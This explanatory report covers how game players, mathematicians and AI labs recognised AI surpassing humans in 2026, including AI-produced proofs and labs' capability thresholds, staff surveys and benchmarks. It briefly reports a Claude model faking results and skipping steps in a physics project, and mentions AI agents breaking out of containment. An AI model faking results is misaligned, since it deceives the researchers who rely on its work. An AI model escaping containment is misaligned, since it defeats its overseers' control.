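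Kasparov and Lee also distinguished playing well from being intelligent or understanding the game. Kasparov conceded that machines play better chess, but told Doggers that Deep Blue was "as intelligent as your alarm clock". Lee said before his match that a defeat would not reduce the value of Go, because the computer would not understand the game's beauty. Both remarks are defensible, since neither program could do anything but play its game. An AI lab leader could say similar things about a model that did the leader's whole job better.

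### What players did next

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. He was 36, past the age when most Go champions peak, so AI may not have been his only reason. Ke, whom AlphaGo had beaten more decisively, kept competing.

Most professionals used the new programs to train. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's move. The quality of human moves had barely changed for decades, then rose after programs surpassed the best players. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had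 tried before, and these became more closely associated with good play. Memorising the program's top-rated moves accounts for only part of the improvement.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes two studies that strengthen the case that the programs caused players to improve, which timing alone cannot prove. In one, play improved only after a strong program became freely available in early 2017, and young players gained the most. In the other, Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

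Professionals' openings changed less. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no major new family of openings appeared. This is compatible with the finding that play improved, because a Go game can last hundreds of moves and most of the improvement could come later in the game. The result also suggests that humans had already found many good openings by themselves, despite Ke's remark.

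Elite chess players improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million decisions with those of strong programs and found no sudden improvement among the top 20 players when programs based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, said in 2019 that DeepMind's AlphaZero had made him a very different player. He went unbeaten for 125 elite games around that time, but the measured quality of his moves was slightly below its early-2010s peak. Kasparov put the gap between Carlsen and the best programs at about 600 rating points, at which Carlsen would be expected to score about three points in a hundred games.

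## How mathematicians, scientists and programmers describe being overtaken

Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is valid, much as chess players can settle who won a game. They have not had to play matches against AI, but during 2026 models solved problems that some mathematicians had spent years on. Many mathematicians, and some physicists and programmers, then described in public what they had believed before and what changed their minds. Each account describes one person's experience in detail but gives little evidence of how common that experience is. The accounts are most informative when compared with what models had achieved by the time each person spoke.

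### What models had achieved by when

In June 2026, top mathematicians still did better than AI on one careful test. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave four systems ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published, so the answers were very unlikely to be in the training data. Husain (2026) reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that anonymous experts judged that no system matched a top mathematician. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others came from UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not compete, because First Proof could not verify that they had worked without human help.

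Major results followed within weeks. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September, according to Scientific American, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

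On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the release covered 372, or about 9%, of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

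First Proof used only problems that some mathematician had already solved, which favoured people because their score was perfect before the test began. OpenAI's release favoured the model, since it used open problems, for which the human score was zero. Neither gave people and models the same new problems and the same amount of time. The October results are still strong evidence that the model had surpassed people at finding proofs, because experts had already spent years trying to solve many of those problems.

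On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Without needing to understand the proof, volunteers confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code ran without errors, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the reasoning.

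djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the new pace was about 16 times as fast. Solutions came both from AI alone and from people who relied heavily on it, so the count measures what the two achieved together.

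### Alarm that came early

Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, became alarmed more than a year before these results. He used to open talks by joking that he was "NI. Naturally intelligent", according to SwimSwam's *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia*. He said in Physics Today's *Q&A: Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* (2026) that he had doubted AI could help with research, partly because earlier versions of ChatGPT ranked 9.11 above 9.8.

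In May 2025, Ono went to a meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians were writing 50 very hard problems to test AI. He found that OpenAI's o4-mini did not always answer a research question correctly, but its responses were sensible and drew on the right papers. A beginning graduate student would have needed at least three or four months to converse at that level. Ono was depressed for the next two months because the model had apparently absorbed what he had spent thirty years learning.

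Ono's alarm was premature, since First Proof's experts still ranked AI systems below top mathematicians a year later. But he was probably right about the narrower point that a model had caught up with his knowledge of the literature.

Ono became more relaxed after that and joined Axiom Math, which builds tools for checking proofs. In April 2026 he described language models as excellent librarians that still make mistakes, and said that computers should take over routine work without replacing scientists. He had earlier taken comfort in the last 3–5% of the effort on a theorem, which can require a new argument that no model could look up. Within six months, OpenAI's model was finding such arguments for hundreds of problems, so Ono, who had been early to raise the alarm, was now late to recognise what models could do. His shares in Axiom may have influenced his later view, but they can't explain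 his original alarm, which came before he joined.

*The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) describes the less sudden experience of Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard. In December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research project as if it were a second-year graduate student. Claude repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. Schwartz spent more than 50 hours correcting it and secretly did his own calculations to check its work. They finished the paper in two weeks, and he estimated it would have taken him three to five months alone.

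Schwartz concluded that there was "no going back", although the model still needed an expert to catch its errors. His estimate of the time saved depends on imagining the project without AI, which the experienced programmers in METR's study did badly. When a colleague wondered whether AI might one day understand quantum gravity but be unable to explain it to people, Schwartz said this would happen "sooner rather than later".

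### Recognition that waited for results

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more cautious in an early-2026 Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Asked for the hardest problem AI could solve, Litt suggested gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a good baseline and mentioned a few open problems that AI had helped to resolve. The baseline was reasonable at the time but badly out of date once the Jacobian conjecture was settled that July.

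Another mathematician, Masoud Kamgarpour, compared AI to a good PhD student in May 2026, but by August he thought it was beyond the best mathematicians. First Proof's June results fit his May judgement. His August judgement was bold because it came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but there was already some evidence for it. Willison (2026) described ten August results from OpenAI on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had tried.

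People were especially slow to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, a Claude model made progress on a related question, raising a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American and Anthropic may both have been right about those techniques, since Alpöge's own timeline of the proof starts with an OpenAI result from October. But the proof came within three months of the articles, so anyone who took them to mean that it was far away was wrong.

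Forecasters did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that just before Alpöge announced his proof, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted one in about 2035, and that as recently as July it had predicted one in the 2040s. Claude also thought success was unlikely, giving an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days.

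Within a week, the market odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the original odds were too low and the new ones an overreaction. Kasparov had likewise gone from underrating Deep Blue to overrating it within days.

Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier he and other sceptics had expected plenty of warning before AI became dangerous. They would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved a Millennium problem. Both had now happened, and he argued that an honest sceptic had to change position. He described the alternative as a "shell game" in which people dismiss each new achievement and promise to reconsider after the next one.

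Aaronson wrote this within days of the Navier–Stokes announcement, so his recognition kept pace with the results. A public test made it harder for him to raise the standard. His prediction that nobody would ever again need him to prove a theorem went beyond the evidence, but the October release made it more plausible.

George Hotz, who earlier in 2026 expected progress to level off, also changed his mind after running tests. He gave several models the first week's assignment from a university course. Only OpenAI's Astra passed every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of three rivals. He also had one Claude model direct several others in building a server, which performed better than anything he could have built in a reasonable time. The title of his post says that AI is smarter than him, but that claim is broader than this evidence, which all comes from programming.

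### Being overtaken on one's own problem

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent most of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) published the messages Moshkovitz sent that night to Aaronson, her husband. She said that the paper seemed to have been written by someone on psychedelics, that it cited irrelevant work and that it was impossible to read without AI. She called the strange recursive construction at its centre "alien craziness".

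She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural construction. If she had judged the paper by its style or its resemblance to her own approach, she could easily have dismissed it. But OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof, so the result's validity didn't depend on her opinion of the writing. She accepted it and expected mathematicians to learn a lot "from the aliens".

Roman Sauer recognised one of his own ideas in the release. He had sometimes made progress by replacing a geometric space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he wrote that the model had used this trick to solve two very different problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". He was well placed to judge, since he knew how surprising it was to see the trick used on them.

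Alpöge gave an unusually detailed account of where Claude surpassed him. According to the statement Mowshowitz quoted, Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas from a simplified problem and found the right setting for them. Claude then "far outpaced" him "near the finish line". One part of the proof deals with a weighted count of the primes up to X. Claude suggested applying a construction called a theta lift √X times in a row, or a thousand times if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

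Alpöge's recognition is well supported, because Lean confirmed the result and he had watched Claude produce the steps he could not. It is weaker evidence that Claude could have succeeded without him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's reporting, which contrasted his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, which benefits when people believe its model is brilliant.

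A model overtook Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London at writing formal proofs partway through a project of his. In 2024 he started a multi-year community effort to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude then produced a complete proof in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". People still relied on him to say what would count as a good check, and in November he published the four questions that the Lean and Mathlib communities used to check the Riemann proof.

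### What people concluded about danger

Aaronson's view of AI risk changed the most. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He wanted researchers to press AI companies to control the pace of progress and solve alignment. Hotz became more afraid of self-improving AI and of one group gaining a decisive advantage. He still thought it unlikely that anyone would use such an advantage to wipe out everybody else, but no longer treated the chance as zero.

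Others who were just as impressed said much less about danger. Ono talked about careers, education and scientists losing their skills. Alpöge described the Riemann proof as "one dawn across science of something far greater". But Yudkowsky thought the methods behind the proof would make AI good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the process works.

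*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an essay by a research mathematician, describes how colleagues reacted to the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone. The year before, they had stared in disbelief when the writer explained it. They still did, but now they also asked what they should do. The writer believed that conversations had persuaded about 20 acquaintances to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%.

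Yet the writer also reported that leading mathematicians were moving to OpenAI without having spent five minutes considering that risk. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, joined OpenAI to work on safety. Recognising that models had surpassed them led some mathematicians to work on making AI safer and others to help build it. AI companies were also an obvious place to work for those who felt their old careers were ending.

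### Reasons for not feeling surpassed

Many scientists accept that models are better at particular tasks but not that models have surpassed them as scientists. Some say people still choose the questions. Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer on leave at Anthropic, told the April panel that every answer raises three more questions, so science might need more people. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argued that the big breakthroughs came when strong professionals asked models to prove important results, and thought the best models felt superhuman but lacked a "spark of genius".

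Alpöge's account supports this view, because he found the setting in which Claude could succeed. The October results support it less, because although people had posed the problems, most solutions needed no further guidance. The model failed on about 90% of OpenAI's list, but that proves little, since people had not solved those problems either. A more informative test would have mathematicians and models each propose new problems, and ask judges who did not know the source which were most worth solving.

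Other objections concern taste. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, complained to Quanta Magazine that a nearly 100-page paper Alpöge had produced with Claude was poorly written. Moshkovitz made similar complaints about the Unique Games paper. Good writing matters because other mathematicians need to learn from a proof, but a badly written proof can still be a better solution than anyone else has found.

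The best argument that mathematicians are not obsolete is that the aim of mathematics is understanding. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were, from a proof that people could read to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was inclined to think the proof was right but said its ideas would take time to understand, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026).

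This objection explains what mathematicians might still do, but it doesn't show that they are better at understanding than models. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same problem, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The models could evidently follow at least parts of a very difficult argument.

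The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release on different grounds. It condemned OpenAI and said that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". This complaint is about who should solve problems, so the group could make it while believing that the model solves them better. Aaronson thought the position untenable because anyone is free to work on an open problem and many people would soon have equally capable models.

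### How the profession responded

Go players could keep competing with one another after losing to AI. djbinder pointed out that mathematicians do not have that option, because a theorem only needs to be proved once. Their institutions therefore had to decide what to reward when a model could supply the proof.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and named, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Despite the limit, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier years.

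According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty proposed a similar change to hiring. They urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understood them. The proposal implies that a long list of recent papers is poor evidence of ability. Conferences and hiring committees can make such changes easily, and they had a practical reason to act quickly, because otherwise they would have had far more papers to judge.

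Researchers also changed how they claim credit. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that people were using Lean proofs as time-stamps, to show that they had a theorem before they had written an explanation of it. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on equations for fluids, held back a result because it did not yet have a Lean proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, moved much more slowly and still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved after the Lean check. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it considers awarding a prize, so its list is weak evidence of what its members believe.

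### Who publishes a change of mind

People who change their minds have more to write about than people who keep their old views, who often say nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mathematicians come to believe that AI has surpassed them. If half of those 100 write about it, and one in twenty of the other 900 explain why they disagree, readers will find 50 accounts of a changed mind and 45 of continued doubt. Readers could then think that about half the profession had been persuaded, when only a tenth had.

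Several of the most striking accounts also come from people with a stake in AI. Alpöge works for Anthropic, Finkbeiner was on leave there and Ono owns shares in an AI company. Proofs and Prompts collected a wider range of reactions, but from people who chose to write within days of the October release. Asking randomly chosen mathematicians the same questions before and after each major result would give better evidence of how the profession's views changed.

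Mathematics also has unusually good ways to check results. Dozens of people ran the code for the Riemann proof themselves and got the same result, whatever they thought of AI or Anthropic. If Alpöge had published only the 250,000 pages of prose, nobody could have read them in a day, and mathematicians might have argued for years about whether Claude had helped to prove anything.

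## How laboratories test whether a model outperforms their own staff

AI companies can test a model against their own employees to see whether it has surpassed them, and their safety policies give them a reason to. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Some thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training AI systems, are defined by which employees a model could replace.

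### Employees as the yardstick

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed in early 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, its grade for an entry-level researcher. It used the answer to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of the AI Safety Levels at which Anthropic tightens its safeguards. Anthropic also accepted that it would have to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that the model could not fully automate research.

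The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used a more senior employee as its benchmark. A model reached the "high" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That level required stronger security. A model reached the "critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time and that pace lasted for several months. OpenAI committed to halting development at that point until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

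Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model crossed the automation threshold if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The company would then need much better protection against theft of the model.

Thresholds like these can change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after seeing early signs that the model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

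Whoever chooses the measure largely decides when a model counts as having surpassed people, as Aguilera Briones argued in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). A company that chooses its own measure may judge correctly, but it has an interest in the result.

None of the three companies chose to compare its models with an executive. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would probably program better than a chief executive who stopped programming years ago, but that would be little evidence of which of them should decide what to build.

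### Benchmarks that run out

The cheapest way to compare a model with people is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks work well until models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some of the clearest evidence of a model overtaking people, because its designers had said in advance where they expected people to stay ahead. The test requires a person or model to work out how an unfamiliar environment operates by acting in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it succeeded. Astra matched and then surpassed the human standard for efficiency.

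Once models score near 100%, a benchmark can no longer show how far ahead they are. On a 50-question test, a model that gets 1% of such questions wrong has about a 61% chance of a perfect score, and a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes has about a 95% chance. A perfect score therefore hardly distinguishes them, although the difference could matter greatly to a company that gives the model thousands of tasks a day.

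Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer much use for showing what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five initially chose a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

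Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and it expected the company to correct this.

Even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence, because fifteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answers as fifteen who each thought the chance was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting employees write down any percentage.

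Anthropic questioned only the employees who rated the model highly, which may also have biased the result. Suppose three of the 16 had overestimated Opus 4.6 and three had underestimated it. Asking only the first three to reconsider would correct only the overestimates, and the staff would then appear to agree that the model falls short. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

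The survey's wording may have pushed employees the same way, since they could easily tell from it which answer would cause less trouble. The title mentioned ASL-4, the opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because programmers in its own trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up. A system card for an earlier Claude model illustrates the difficulty. The median estimate among heavy users at Anthropic was that AI made them twice as productive, but the mean was more than three times, so a few must have given far higher estimates than the rest.

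METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. The survey is better evidence about whether staff would recognise a model that could replace a colleague. Nearly a third of the employees first gave an answer implying that Opus 4.6 might be able to, but none clearly stood by it after the company spoke with them.

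### Measuring how much faster research has become

Anthropic had tried to rule out that a model could fully replace a researcher. METR's most important objection was that AI could be improving at a dangerous speed even without such a model. For example, AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

In its second Risk Report, from August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to a blog post on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished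 strong models from stronger ones.

Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

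In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A threshold based on speed can also lag far behind a model's ability to outperform staff. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

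1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose programming is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times as fast. The researcher finishes everything 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the total would only double. A model could therefore be far better than every employee at half of their work before a company's research became twice as fast. OpenAI made a related point in September, when it wrote that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more of its researchers' time and limit further progress.

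METR measured Anthropic's pace of progress from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free.

On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

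This estimate concerns how quickly the models improved, whereas Anthropic's August figure concerned how much faster its staff worked with AI. Both are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below two, so a leader could defend a figure of 1.8 to justify continuing or 2.2 to justify stopping.

Outsiders can't settle whether a laboratory's model outperforms its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

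### What researchers hand over to agents

OpenAI studied the work its researchers delegated to AI agents. It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates differed even more by type of work, and the agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

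These figures come from real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. But they don't compare agents with employees, because no employee attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. People also abandon tasks, misunderstand requests and need help from colleagues. To judge the agents' 46% unaided success rate against staff, we would need a comparable rate for employees, which OpenAI did not publish.

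Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If four-fifths of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 70%. If researchers gain confidence and delegate mostly hard tasks, so that only one-fifth are easy, the rate falls to 40%, even though the agents are no worse. The rate would rise if researchers instead learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI did, only partly solves the problem, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

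OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the October figures, the same agents failed, or needed help with, about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern may ask for help and the agents often needed it, but how capable the agents appear depends heavily on the measure used.

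Researchers' habits are also evidence. OpenAI reported that fewer people were asking questions in one of its main technical support channels, apparently because coding agents could answer them. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. These researchers seem to have recognised that, at least for troubleshooting, an agent was better or more convenient than a colleague. Their behaviour is more convincing than a survey answer because they did not have to consider a threshold and would have lost time if the agents had been useless.

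Udinmwen reported that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day. A company that spends this much on agents evidently values their work, but it might value it because agents are fast and tireless, even if its staff are more skilled.

### Timed comparisons with experts

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same problem, tools and budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for experimental taste, defined as skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results, so that the test would separate this skill from programming. Claude was not told whether it was working for a human.

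The eight tasks covered work such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant could use one high-end AI chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant research for four to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard.

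The main measure was how much chip time each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time.

If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. These results are good evidence that the model had surpassed strong researchers at these tasks, especially since its average attempts were compared with the best human ones.

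The recent acceleration looks sharper in the multiplier than in the final results. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of models' final solutions, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

A small advantage in quality can be a large advantage in time, because progress on a hard problem usually slows with time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.91 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that always scores 10% higher than the expert after the same number of hours reaches 1.0 after about 20 hours. It takes half as long as the expert, so its multiplier is 2. A leader who hears that a model is "twice as good as our best researcher" should ask whether that refers to quality or time.

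Models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this does not show that people were ahead.

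A clear score also seems to have helped the models. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told models only that somebody would eventually score their work. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, enough to move it from slightly ahead of the experts to well behind them. The comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it matters for lab leaders, who rarely see a score for their decisions.

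TasteVal also gave every participant the problem to solve. *rTaste* (2026) came closer to testing whether models can choose a problem, by asking them to read a recent paper and propose small experiments inspired by it. Most proposals were sound, but most also tested the paper itself or extended it in ways many researchers would have suggested, and few opened a new direction. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether researchers would have done better.

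### When the answer key is worse than the model

Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer in all these tests, and that becomes harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Experts can make mistakes when they write an answer key. If the key to a test of 50 physics calculations contains five wrong answers that nobody has noticed, a model that made no mistakes would score 45, while one that had learned to make the experts' mistakes could score 50. Physicists could correct the key by checking the calculations for faulty steps.

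Judgements about research are much harder to correct. Anthropic's TASTE test (unrelated to TasteVal) uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Researchers' initial opinions agreed barely more often than chance. The test's designers then let raters discuss their scores and removed the less confident ones. Other researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time.

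Claude Fable 5 scored 60% when it reasoned at length on TASTE, which grades a model's choice of proposals by whether it matches the researchers' choice. The model may have been worse than the researchers at choosing, but a model with better judgement would also lose points whenever it correctly preferred a proposal they had underrated. The test cannot distinguish these cases because nobody carried out all the proposals to see which produced useful results. A model that surpassed the researchers could not demonstrate it on this test, since the highest score goes to complete agreement with them.

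Laboratories can test a model without a fixed answer key by asking judges to compare its work with a person's. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic study of real research sessions, in which judges preferred the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 to the human researcher's 50% of the time, and the one proposed by Claude Mythos 60% of the time. By the judges' preferences, Opus 4.7 was about as good as the researchers and Mythos was somewhat better. But the judges were picking the step that looked more promising, and finding out which one worked would require trying both.

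Manheim uses chess to illustrate the problem. If grandmasters had been asked to grade chess programs' moves from 1970 onward, the method would have worked for decades, because the programs were weaker than the graders. It would have begun to fail in the late 1990s and been meaningless ten years later, because the best moves were often ones no grandmaster would have chosen. Chess avoided this because programs could play one another, and the results showed how much stronger each new one was.

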